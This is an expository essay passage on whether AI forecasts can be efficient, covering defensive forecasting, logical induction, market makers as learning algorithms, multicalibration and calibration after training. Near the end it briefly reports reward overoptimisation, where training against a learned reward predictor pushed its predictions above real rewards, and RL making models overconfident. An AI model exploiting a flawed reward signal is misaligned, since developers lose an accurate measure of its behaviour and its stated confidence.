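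The commenter seems right about danger. Deference is a more demanding use of the idea, because a user who can predict even one kind of error should overrule the AI when that error comes up. But deference too can be sensible without full efficiency. Suppose a user and an AI disagree on many yes-or-no questions, and the user turns out to be right 10% of the time. The user does best by accepting the AI's answer every time, unless something about a question shows that it is one of the 10%.

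## A market simulated inside one reasoner

A single program can reproduce a market of Kelly bettors by reweighting a list of forecasting rules. Its forecast is then an average of the rules' forecasts, so if they are all too high, it is too high as well. Traders in a real market can also look at the price itself and bet that it is wrong. A program can simulate this by working out what bets a trader would place against each forecast it might give, then choosing a forecast at which those bets earn nothing.

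### Choosing a forecast that leaves nothing to bet on

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game between a forecaster and a bettor called Skeptic. In each round, the forecaster gives a probability p that an event will happen. Skeptic then buys S shares at a price of p, each of which pays $1 if the event happens. (A negative S means selling.) If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, Skeptic gains

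S(y − p).

Skeptic's total gain measures how badly the forecasts have failed. Vovk and colleagues cite a theorem that any statistical test of the forecasts can be written as a betting strategy like this. A forecaster who can stop a strategy from making money can therefore pass the corresponding test.

Now make Skeptic move first in each round, by announcing how many shares it will buy at every possible price. This gives the forecaster a function S(p). If the function is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, the forecaster can always prevent a gain:

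- If S(p) is zero at some price, forecast that price. Skeptic then places no bet.
- If S(p) is positive at every price, forecast 1. Skeptic pays $1 for shares that can never pay more than $1.
- If S(p) is negative at every price, forecast 0. Skeptic sells shares for nothing.

A continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between, so the list covers every case. For example, if Skeptic wants to buy 0.7 − p shares at price p, the forecaster says 0.7. The proof requires no assumptions about the events, so it holds even if an adversary decides the outcome after hearing the forecast.

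The forecaster can succeed without knowing anything about the events, but its forecasts are only as good as Skeptic's strategy. Vovk and colleagues illustrate this with a Skeptic that tests only whether the forecasts are right on average. If the event has happened more often than the forecasts implied, this Skeptic buys at any price, so the forecaster says 1. If it has happened less often, the forecaster says 0. The total error never exceeds 1, so the average error approaches zero, but the forecaster always claims to be certain and is often wrong.

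A better Skeptic checks each range of forecasts separately, and a forecaster playing against it produces calibrated probabilities. A calibrated forecaster can still ignore useful information, so Vovk and colleagues also let Skeptic's bets depend on what the forecaster learns before each round. For instance, if Skeptic looks for errors in forecasts about tunnels, the forecaster has to avoid a consistent bias about tunnels.

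They tested a simple version in which Skeptic buys

S(p) = Σ K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)

shares. The sum runs over past rounds, and K gives more weight to rounds whose forecast pᵢ was close to p. Skeptic therefore buys at prices where similar forecasts have been too low. The program found a price with S(p) = 0 by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices, and ten halvings were enough. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost identical to the proportion of ones so far. Vovk and colleagues then added 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. The program's forecasts fell fairly quickly and later rose again, pausing near 0.5, whereas the overall proportion of ones would still have been about 25% after all the zeros.

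The method fails if Skeptic's demand can jump. A Skeptic that buys one share at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price always bets, and the event can always turn out in its favour. The statistician A. P. Dawid used this idea to construct a sequence that defeats every forecaster, in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Against this sequence, defensive forecasts approach 0.5. They are still on the wrong side of 0.5 every time, but a Skeptic whose demand changes gradually bets almost nothing so close to 0.5. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that the forecaster can also handle sudden jumps if it may choose its forecast partly at random.

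According to *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), an analyst can use forecasts made this way as if chance had produced the outcomes with the stated probabilities. That holds for the tests the forecaster prepared for, but gives little assurance about other tests. So far, the forecaster has faced only one Skeptic.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

An AI may have all the facts it needs but lack the time to work out what follows from them. Ordinary probability theory cannot describe this kind of uncertainty, because it has a rule that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the rules of arithmetic, so anyone who obeys the probability rule must be as sure of it as they are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if they have never calculated the digit.

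In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) designed a reasoner that can be uncertain about mathematical statements and improve its probabilities as it computes. They treat its probabilities as prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner sets new prices every day. It should find good prices long before the proofs arrive.

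A trader in this market is a program. On day n it receives all prices through that day and places orders to buy or sell shares. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices. It must also be efficient, which means that its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ (polynomial time).

To decide whether a trader has beaten the market, Garrabrant and colleagues have to value shares in statements that nobody has proved or disproved. They consider every way of labelling the statements true or false that is consistent, by simple logic, with the proofs so far, and value the trader's holdings in each case. A trader beats, or exploits, the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but can rise without end.

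The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices. A logical inductor is any reasoner whose prices meet this criterion.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents every day from then on, so the criterion rules out such a price.

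A trader can also profit from statements that the prover never settles. If the prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, but not which, one share of each is worth at least $1 in total. A trader that buys ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents, spends $5 on holdings worth at least $10. As with the German bonds, the trader doesn't need to know which price is wrong.

### How the algorithm works

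Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet the criterion, by giving an algorithm with three parts.

The first part, MarketMaker, sets prices that a single trader cannot beat. With one statement, it could use the forecaster's argument against Skeptic. With many statements, the trader's demand for one share can depend on the prices of all the others, so MarketMaker needs a more general argument. Imagine adjusting every price p by adding the number of shares T(p) that the trader orders at the current prices, while keeping the result between 0 and 1:

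new price = max(0, min(1, p + T(p))).

Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that a continuous adjustment of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either orders nothing, buys only at $1 or sells only at $0, so it cannot gain. For example, if the trader demands 0.7 − p shares of one statement, the adjustment turns any price p into p + (0.7 − p) = 0.7, so the fixed point is 0.7.

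The theorem guarantees that these prices exist but gives no method for finding them exactly. MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough that the trader's order on day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements are true. The trader's total gain over all days is therefore at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1.

The inductor must withstand every polynomial-time trader, so a second part, TradingFirm, combines them all into one by adding up their orders. It gives later traders on its list smaller weights. Suppose there were only two, one demanding 0.7 − p shares with a weight of ½ and the other demanding 0.3 − p with a weight of ¼. Their combined demand is

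½(0.7 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.425 − 0.75p,

which is zero at a price of about 0.567. The price is an average of 0.7 and 0.3 that gives the first trader twice as much weight as the second.

At that price, the first trader buys 0.067 shares and the second sells 0.067. Their orders cancel, but each trader still holds a bet, and one will gain what the other loses. Limiting their combined gain therefore doesn't limit what one trader can gain. If the second trader could keep losing forever, the first could keep winning, and the combined profit that MarketMaker limits would still be zero.

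The third part, Budgeter, prevents this by capping each trader's losses. It shrinks any order that could push a trader's losses past its budget in a case the proofs haven't ruled out. If a trader with a budget of $1 may already have lost 60 cents and places an order that could lose another 80 cents, Budgeter halves the order. A trader that could already have lost its whole budget has to stop trading, while one with secure gains can risk those gains as well as its budget. Traders therefore gain and lose influence much as they do in a real market.

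Nobody knows in advance how much a successful strategy has to risk, so TradingFirm includes every trader many times, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b). The most that all of them together can lose, after weighting, is

Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = $2.

The proof that no trader exploits the market now takes only a few steps. Let G be the gain of trader k with budget b. All the traders together can gain at most $1, and the others can lose at most $2, so this trader's weighted gain cannot exceed $3:

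2^(−k−b) × G ≤ 3, and so G ≤ 3 × 2^(k+b).

Trader 10 with a budget of $5 can therefore gain at most $98,304, however long it trades. If some trader could make unlimited profits without losing more than b dollars, Budgeter would never interfere with the version with a budget of b dollars, and that version's gains would exceed its limit.

This single program has a counterpart for each of the mechanisms that reduce errors in market prices. Its simulated traders push prices towards values at which they would stop trading, and those that lose run out of money. In place of traders with different information, it has a list of every polynomial-time trader. For any error that a polynomial-time trader can profit from, the list therefore includes one that bets against it, whereas twenty copies of a language model can all miss the same error.

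The traders also need to know much less than forecasters do. One trader might only compare the price of a statement with the price of its double negative, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Garrabrant and colleagues think the method works partly because each trader can correct one small inconsistency without an opinion on whether the statement is true.

### What the inductor learns

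*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, lists twelve properties that earlier writers wanted in a reasoner of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors for only two of them, and the other ten turned out to follow. The two were that a computer should be able to run the method and that nobody should be able to exploit it in practice.

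Each proof starts by assuming that the prices lack some good property, then describes a trader that would profit. If the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, for example, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, making 20 cents each time while never holding more than one share. No trader can do this forever, so every price must eventually settle. Similar arguments show that the prices become logically consistent in the limit.

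A logical inductor can also learn patterns well before it sees proofs. For example, a computer program might always output 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general and each run takes longer than the last. By day n, the inductor learns to give a probability close to 1 to the claim that run n will output one of these numbers, even if that run won't finish until long afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. Where no efficient program can find a pattern, the inductor learns the overall frequency instead. If distant digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, it gives each one about a 10% chance of being a 7.

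The result closest to Yudkowsky's definition of efficiency concerns bias. Any efficient rule can be used to select statements, including one that uses the prices themselves. If the average difference between the selected statements' prices and their truth values (1 if true, 0 if false) settles, it settles at zero. It must settle if the rule leaves enough time to work out each statement's truth value before the inductor prices the next one. An observer limited to efficient rules therefore cannot find a lasting bias to predict.

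Calibration is a special case in which the rule picks out, for example, statements priced near 80%. But even a faultless reasoner can look badly calibrated for a long time. Suppose statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and one unpredictable digit of π decides whether a whole group is true. The right probability for each statement is 50%. If the group of a billion turns out true, at least 90% of the statements so far will be true. Someone keeping a tally would conclude that the reasoner was much too cautious, even though it had been wrong about only a few digits.

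The inductor's current price for a statement approaches the price it expects to set later, so its revisions should not be predictable. Nordhaus found that revisions to economic forecasts are predictable. The inductor also learns to rely on its later probabilities. Conditional on its later probability for a statement being above 95%, its current probability for that statement is at least about 95%.

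Yudkowsky assumed that an AI would correct any bias it could find. For logical inductors, this is a theorem that covers every bias a polynomial-time trader can exploit.

Self-reference causes problems for many theories of reasoning but does little harm here. A low price would make the statement "this statement's price on day n will be below 80 cents" true and worth buying, while a high price would make it false and worth selling. As the inductor learns how such statements work, the statement's price approaches 80 cents. Efficient traders then cannot tell which side of 80 cents the price will fall on, just as a gradual Skeptic could not tell 0.4999 from 0.5001.

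### How much the guarantees are worth

Someone with enough computing power to calculate that price exactly would know whether it was below 80 cents, and so whether the statement was true. The inductor is therefore not efficient relative to that person. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their method works with other limits on the traders' computing time. A stricter limit would produce a faster but "dumber" inductor.

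An ordinary human critic is probably less of a threat in the long run, since any method a person can follow in practice could presumably be written as an efficient program. But the limit of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars allows trader 100, with a budget of only $1, to gain up to about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars, so a person using the same strategy could keep predicting the inductor's errors for a very long time without contradicting any theorem.

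The criterion doesn't constrain the early prices. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the sequence would still satisfy it, because no trader can make an infinite profit in a million days. No one can write a program that gives, for every provable statement, a date by which its price will be close to $1. With such a program, a computer could decide whether any given statement was provable. It would search for a proof while checking the price, and if the price was still too low after the date, that would show there was no proof. Logicians have shown that no computer can decide this for every statement.

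"Logical Induction" says that the inductor has an "abysmal runtime" and is not intended for practical use. It is slow because MarketMaker tries one list of prices after another and TradingFirm keeps adding programs to simulate. The paper compares the inductor to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out but resembles many practical methods that combine several predictors.

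Simulated competition also doesn't replace outside information. The theorem prover settles the traders' bets, much as the weather settles bets on rain. If the prover never settles a statement, the traders can still make its price consistent with the prices of other statements, but they cannot bring it closer to the truth.

### Bidding for control of a decision

Logical induction produces forecasts but does not choose actions or which questions to think about. It could be extended to estimate the reward from each available option and take the best, but the agent would never see what reward the other options would have given. If it wrongly believes that the coast road is slow, it won't take that road, so no trader gets the chance to profit by correcting the belief. The agent could fix this by sometimes choosing at random. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive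 Rationality*, discuss this solution but find it implausible that a rational agent should have to randomise.

Strategies can compete for control of a single agent through auctions. The agent faces a series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The strategies, called hypotheses, are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. They bid on each decision, and none can bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays the reward it promised and receives the reward the agent actually gets. A hypothesis that promises 0.8 loses 0.3 if it delivers 0.5, but it breaks even and can keep bidding if it delivers what it promised.

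A good hypothesis might have bad luck early on, so the agent gives every hypothesis a small daily allowance. For example, hypothesis i could receive 1/(n × i²) on day n. Over time this adds up to an unlimited amount for each hypothesis, so the agent keeps testing any that continue to promise more than it expects to get. But the total allowance across all hypotheses on day n is about 1.64/n, so the average allowance per day shrinks towards zero, and so does the average loss from believing false promises.

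Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates of its own rewards are not too high on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent has tested it, and the total by which its rewards fell short of its promises grows without limit.

In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a known payment x and a payment equal to a distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The agent cannot calculate the digit in time. One hypothesis recommends the known payment and predicts a reward of x, which is always correct. Another recommends the digit and predicts a reward slightly less than ½, and the digit pays at least that much on average. The agent has no grounds to reject either hypothesis, so it must learn to earn about as much as the better of the two. It can do that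 only by choosing the digit when x is below ½ and the known payment when x is above ½.

In another example, option A pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. The agent learns to choose A, since B never pays when chosen. It fails every time by the standard of regret, because B would have paid 0.5 more. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore reject regret here and compare promises only with rewards the agent received.

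An auction of this kind partly supplies a precedent for efficient choices, which markets lack. No hypothesis in the class can keep identifying better ways for the agent to earn its immediate reward and also prove accurate when tested. However, the agent considers only the reward from its present decision and ignores the effect on later ones. It also needs to make many decisions and survive its mistakes, so someone designing a nuclear reactor could not repeatedly test bad designs until their supporters ran out of money.

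As with logical induction, the agent needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Two such agents playing a game against each other can settle on almost any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself, so meeting the two conditions doesn't ensure that they will do well together. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory could help build better systems.

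### What this implies for trained networks

These constructions prove that competition between separate agents is not necessary in principle. However, present language models have no built-in list of traders with budgets, and they do not search for a fixed point before answering.

A network could still have learned to do something similar, but there is little evidence that any has. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm resembles ensemble methods, which combine several predictors and are common in machine learning. This similarity in design doesn't show what happens inside a trained network, and neither they nor Oesterheld and colleagues report experiments on networks.

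The nearest evidence comes from models that raise objections to their own reasoning and sometimes change their answers in response. In a simulated market, an objection that was usually wrong would lose its influence, but in Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 kept acting on objections that did more harm than good. Some newer models review their work more successfully, but they could do so just by being better at checking, without any internal record of which objections had proved right.

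Developers could also build a simple version of the market around an existing network. They would treat the network's forecast as information available before each round, write a Skeptic to bet on the errors they were worried about, and publish the price at which it stopped betting. If the network underestimated the chance that tunnels would run over budget, a Skeptic that bet on tunnels would learn this from past projects and push the published forecast up. This would take very little computing if it handled one event at a time and used a modest list of tests. It would need a steady supply of outcomes, and it would not correct errors that nobody had thought to list.

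## Training as a substitute for trading losses

A network's errors have consequences during training even without a simulated market. Suppose a network gives an event a 30% chance and the event happens. A trader who had bought a share for 30 cents would have gained 70 cents. Training has no trader, but a loss function penalizes the forecast. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

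The trader's gain appears in this calculation too. A network that forecasts a yes-or-no event typically ends by multiplying some inputs xᵢ by parameters wᵢ and converting the total into a probability p. If the penalty is the logarithmic score, gradient descent changes each of these parameters by

η(y − p)xᵢ,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and η is a small number called the learning rate. The factor y − p is exactly what a trader gains on a share bought at price p. Here it is 0.7, so the parameters shift towards a higher forecast the next time similar inputs appear. Parameters in earlier parts of the network change by a longer version of the same calculation.

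Trading moves wealth between traders without changing their forecasting methods, whereas gradient descent changes the methods themselves. A network in training therefore isn't limited to the rules it started with, unlike a program that reweights a fixed list of rules.

### Market makers and learning algorithms

Some prediction markets rely on an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to buy or sell and raises the price of a share as people buy it. In a popular design by the economist Robin Hanson, the price of outcome i is

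pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/b),

where qᵢ is the number of shares in that outcome that traders hold and b sets how slowly prices move. With two outcomes and b = 100, both prices start at 50 cents. A trader who buys 20 shares in one outcome pays $10.50 and pushes its price up to 55 cents. The market maker can lose money, but never more than b ln N dollars with N outcomes, or $69.31 here.

*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) turns such a program into a learning algorithm by replacing its traders with data. In the paper's setup, a forecaster listens to several experts, each of whom suffers a loss between 0 and 1 in every round. The forecaster sets up a pretend market with one kind of share for each expert and sells shares in each expert in proportion to that expert's loss. The resulting prices are the weights to put on the experts' advice.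 If the forecaster sells 10 shares per point of loss, and Ann has lost two more points than Ben, then Ann's weight is 45% and Ben's is 55%.

These are the same weights that a standard learning algorithm called Weighted Majority would choose. Chen and Vaughan use the limit on the market maker's losses to limit the forecaster's regret. The best expert's total loss determines what the market maker would owe if that expert's shares paid out, and the forecaster's own total loss determines, approximately, how much money the market maker has taken in. The gap between them is the regret, and with the right learning rate it is at most

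2√(T ln N)

after T rounds with N experts. With 1,000 experts, the average regret per round is at most 0.053 after 10,000 rounds and 0.005 after a million. The limit for Kelly traders was much tighter, at 6.9 nats in total, but it applied only to logarithmic penalties. This one covers any losses between 0 and 1, even if an adversary picks them.

Prices must not move too fast. Suppose two experts lose 0.5 and 0 in the first round, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 0, alternating from there. A forecaster who always follows the expert with the better record picks the wrong one in every round after the first, although each expert is wrong only about half the time. A market maker with a large b would keep both weights near 50%. A low learning rate similarly steadies training.

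Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Interpreting prediction markets*, studied a market maker that trades with people instead of data. Kelly bettors arrive one at a time, with beliefs drawn at random from a population, and each trade moves the price. They prove that the price follows stochastic mirror descent, a close relative of the gradient descent used in training. This procedure reduces the relative entropy between the traders' average belief and the price. The price therefore tends toward the average belief, which may be wrong.

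In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Each trader starts out thinking the coin is probably close to fair, or at least equally likely to favour either side, then privately sees six tosses. On average, the traders then put the chance of heads at 58.6%. In a simulation of 2,000 trades, the price kept fluctuating and was usually well away from this figure, although the average of all the prices stayed close to it. The researchers recommend making the market more liquid over time so that the price settles down, much as developers reduce the learning rate towards the end of training.

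Training has an advantage over trading because each example moves the forecast towards what happened rather than what somebody believed. If every engineer forgets the access roads, a market maker that trades with those engineers will arrive at a price that omits them. A network trained on the final costs of finished bridges will include that expense in its forecasts, even if nobody notices that the engineers left it out.

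### Tests that look for systematic errors

A model with low average loss can still make predictable errors, so it helps to specify which errors training should remove. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) treat this as a fairness problem in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They imagine a bank that gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. These forecasts can be perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole and still be far too low for the members who are well able to repay.

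An auditor who looks at the results afterwards can always find some group that did better than forecast, but that group may just have been lucky. The auditor therefore has to choose a class of tests in advance. Each test c gives every case x a number between −1 and 1, using only information available before the outcome. The forecasts f are multiaccurate if, for every test in the class,

|E[c(x)(y − f(x))]| ≤ a,

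where a is some small tolerance. They are multicalibrated if this still holds when the tests can use the forecast f(x) as well as the case.

The left side is the average profit of a trader who buys c(x) shares at a price of f(x), or of one who places the opposite bets. Each test therefore corresponds to a trading strategy, and multicalibrated forecasts are inexploitable in the sense that no trader using one of these strategies can make more than *a* cents per forecast on average. Multiaccuracy protects only against traders who bet without looking at the price.

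Suppose every tunnel has a 50% chance of running over budget, but a forecaster gives half of them a 20% chance and the other half an 80% chance. A test on all tunnels misses the errors because they cancel, but a test on only the tunnels with forecasts above 50% detects them.

### The auditing loop

If a test does find an error, the developer can use the test itself to correct it. Let e = y − f be the forecast's error, and suppose a test's average product with the error, E[ce], is at least a. (If it is −a or less, reverse the sign of the test.) Add a times the test to every forecast. The new squared loss is

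E[(e − ac)²] = E[e²] − 2aE[ce] + a²E[c²].

The middle term removes at least 2a². The last term adds back at most a², because c is always between −1 and 1. So the loss falls by at least a². If a corrected forecast is below 0 or above 1, moving it to the nearer of the two can only reduce the loss further.

For example, suppose half of a city's projects are tunnels, which run over budget 50% of the time, and half are bridges, which do so 10% of the time. A forecaster who says 30% for every project is calibrated. Take a test that gives 1 to tunnels and −1 to bridges. The product of the test and the forecast error averages 0.2. Adding 0.2 times the test changes the forecasts to 50% for tunnels and 10% for bridges, which are the correct rates. The average squared loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17, a drop of 0.2².

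The developer then looks for another test that reveals an error and repeats the correction. Squared loss starts no higher than 1 and can't go below 0, so there can be at most 1/a² corrections, or 400 when a = 0.05. A forecaster that starts by predicting 50% every time has an initial loss of 0.25, so it needs at most 100. These limits don't depend on the number of tests in the class.

This loop corrects errors as arbitrage does, but nobody has to profit from them. The test that finds an error directly changes the forecast. The hard part is finding a test that the forecast fails. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for a rich class of tests, this is about as hard as finding a rule that does slightly better than chance on noisy data, a well-known problem in machine learning. The developer also needs enough data to tell a real error from random variation.

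Rare cases are a more serious weakness. If tunnels make up only 1% of projects, the test that picks them out can't have an average product above 0.01, even if every tunnel forecast is completely wrong. A developer using a tolerance of 0.05 would never detect these errors. To guarantee an error of no more than ten percentage points on tunnels, the developer would need a tolerance of 0.001, which would raise the limit on corrections from 400 to a million.

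### What low loss guarantees

Ordinary training has no auditor, but it does reduce the loss, and every test the network fails reveals a way to reduce the loss further. A network with very low loss therefore plausibly has few systematic errors left. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a precise version of this for calibration.

A forecast can be adjusted using only its own value, for example by replacing every 70% with 60%. With any strictly proper scoring rule, where only the true belief gets the best expected score, forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower the expected loss. If events happen at a different frequency from the one forecast, replacing the forecast with that frequency would lower the loss.

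A network can't make every imaginable adjustment, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gradual ones, where the size of the adjustment changes no faster than the forecast does. Let g be the most that a gradual adjustment could take off the squared loss, and let s be the calibration error as measured by gradual tests of the forecast. Then

s² ≤ g ≤ 2s.

If no gradual adjustment could reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. This holds even if the network is far from the best possible forecaster.

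Minimising the loss does not always produce such a network. Suppose a measurement x is spread evenly from −3 to 1 when the answer is no, and from −1 to 3 when it is yes, and both answers are equally common. Between −1 and 1, the right probability is 50%. Logistic regression, a simple forecasting method, has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its forecasts rise steadily through this range and are badly calibrated. It could also forecast 50% everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

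A deep network can make gradual adjustments by using a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues offer the plausible conjecture that if an easy adjustment would lower the loss, training would already have made it, or the developers would have added a layer. The conjecture also explains why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Those networks were trained on small datasets until they had nearly memorised the examples, so a low loss on those examples was a poor guide to the loss on new ones. Large language models are mostly trained on each piece of text only once, so the two losses are nearly the same.

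### Large networks and smaller tests

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond calibration to tests that can use all the information in a case. It covers every test that a network with k nodes, or basic computing units, can carry out. The forecaster is a larger network with n nodes and the lowest squared loss possible for its size.

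If one of the tests finds an error of more than a, the auditing loop's correction can be built into the network by adding the test's k nodes and two more that keep the forecast between 0 and 1. The new network has n + k + 2 nodes, and its loss is lower by more than a². So the original network can fail the test only if adding k + 2 nodes to a network of its size lowers the best possible loss by more than a².

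That can't happen at many sizes, because the loss has only a total distance of 1 to fall. The number of unlucky sizes is at most

(k + 2)/a².

For tests with 1,000 nodes and a = 0.05, this is 400,800. A developer who picked a size at random from the first 400 million would have about a 0.1% chance of picking an unlucky one. At every other size, the network with the lowest loss is multicalibrated against all the tests, even if its forecasts are poor overall. Slightly penalizing each extra node avoids the unlucky sizes altogether.

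Real training violates several of the theorem's assumptions. Gradient descent doesn't search all possible networks of a given size, and nobody knows how close it gets to the best one. The proof also measures loss over the whole population of cases, while developers have limited data. Błasiok and colleagues call their model "highly unrealistic" for these reasons, and they warn readers not to conclude that multicalibration follows automatically from low loss.

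The theorem is still a useful version of Yudkowsky's argument that a capable AI would correct its own errors. It defines the more capable system as a larger network and the observer as a smaller network that sees the same inputs. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover an observer who runs a network of the same size as the forecaster's or knows something the forecaster doesn't.

### How much error real training leaves

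Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how much an explicit auditing loop adds to ordinary training. They ran auditing algorithms more than 45,000 times on tables of personal data, images and text, and checked calibration in 10 to 20 groups per dataset, such as older people or Black women. For simple networks on tabular data, the corrections didn't improve calibration in the worst-calibrated group. They could help initially poorly calibrated models and larger vision and language models, though the largest language model had only 90 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

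Hansen and colleagues point out that almost every imperfect model fails on some group, because one can define the group as all the cases the model gets wrong. But a test might have to be as complex as the model itself to pick out those cases in advance, so such a group is no use to an observer who wants to predict the errors.

Commercial models appear to leave more correctable error in their forecasts. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction method that Meta runs on hundreds of its models. The method trains a set of decision trees on the model's inputs and its forecast to find where the forecasts are too high or too low, so nobody has to list the groups to check. It corrects those forecasts, then repeats the process on the corrected ones until the loss on separate data stops falling.

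On 120 models in use at Meta, the correction lowered the logarithmic loss for 88.7% and a standard measure of calibration error for 86%. The median reduction in loss was only 1.4%, but for a tenth of the models it was more than 26%. The median calibration error fell by over half. In separate live comparisons, 24 of 27 models did significantly better with the new method than with the simpler calibration method they already used.

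So professional developers had deployed models with errors that another program could predict from the same inputs. The models sorted cases into two classes, and the 27 in the live comparisons were built from decision trees, so the results don't contradict a theorem about ideal networks. But they show that developers shouldn't assume training has found every easy improvement.

The correction was also cheap, and Meta could pay for it directly, whereas market prices have to stay somewhat wrong so that traders can profit from research. But training mostly corrects errors in common cases, because they contribute most to the average loss, while a trader can make a living from one neglected company.

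### Questions without outcomes

Training can penalise a forecast only once someone knows the answer, which may take decades. Markets have much the same problem, though a trader who expects others to change their minds can at least bet on next year's price.

Language models get around the shortage of outcomes by first learning to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Every word provides a prediction to score, but the score only measures how well the model predicted what somebody wrote. If engineers' reports always leave out the access roads, a perfectly calibrated model of those reports will predict estimates that leave them out too, so its low loss isn't evidence about the cost of bridges. The model may also have read what the bridges eventually cost and could then give a better estimate, but pretraining alone doesn't make it do so when it is continuing an engineer's report.

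### Inputs unlike the training data

Multicalibration is defined by averages over a particular mix of cases. The forecaster who says 30% for every project is right on average in a city where half the projects are tunnels. In a city where 90% are tunnels, 46% of projects will run over budget, so the same forecast will be 16 points too low. The corrected forecaster, who says 50% for tunnels and 10% for bridges, would be right in both cities. A rich class of tests therefore gives some protection against a change in the mix.

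Training gives no guarantee about a kind of project that never appeared in it. The regret limit for a market maker holds whatever happens, because the program keeps adjusting its weights as losses come in, though the limit only compares the program with its experts. A trained network's behaviour on a new kind of case depends on how it happens to generalise. Go programs that train against themselves have lost to amateurs who steered the game into kinds of positions that never appeared in training.

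### Rewards other than accuracy

After pretraining, developers usually train language models further by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and gradient descent makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. This can improve the model's answers while making its probabilities less accurate.

Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. Under the logarithmic score, the model does best by giving A a probability of 60%. Now suppose it gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability p, its expected reward is

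0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest when p = 1. Training therefore pushes the probability of A from 60% towards 100%. The model's answers become right 60% of the time instead of 52%, but anyone who reads its probabilities as confidence will find it far too sure of itself.

OpenAI reported this pattern for GPT-4 in 2023. After pretraining, its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but they matched much less well after the later training. GPT-4 is an old model, but the incentive is the same for any model whose reward depends only on whether its answer is right. Developers can change the incentive by asking the model to state its confidence and subtracting a Brier penalty from the reward.

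The reward itself may also be a forecast. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model learned from rewards that a second model predicted, instead of from the results of real runs. When the researchers left the predictor unchanged, its predictions drifted above the real rewards and were about 2.0 too high by step 96 of training. When they repeatedly refitted it to the results of real runs, its predictions were 0.85 too high at step 96 and only 0.17 too high at step 128.

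Training favours actions with high predicted reward, including those the predictor overrates, so an observer who knows nothing else about the system should expect the predictions to be too high. More training against the same predictor is likely to make this error worse. In a market, by contrast, traders who kept paying too much for the same thing would run short of money.

### Correction that stops at deployment

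The refitted predictor stayed fairly accurate because real results kept arriving. Most AI users, however, use a network whose parameters no longer change. If the network underestimates the cost of tunnels on Monday and a tunnel runs over budget on Tuesday, it will make the same estimate on Wednesday. A user can point out the error, and the model may account for it for the rest of the conversation, but its parameters stay the same.

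Developers can collect outcomes after release and use them to retrain the model or to run an auditing loop like Meta's on its forecasts. Either would restore the correction that a market gets from continued trading, but with a delay that depends on how soon outcomes arrive and how often the developer acts on them. Until then, an observer who records the model's mistakes is learning from evidence that has not been used to correct the model, so even a model with no predictable errors at release can develop some.

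## Superhuman Go programs with errors that amateurs can exploit

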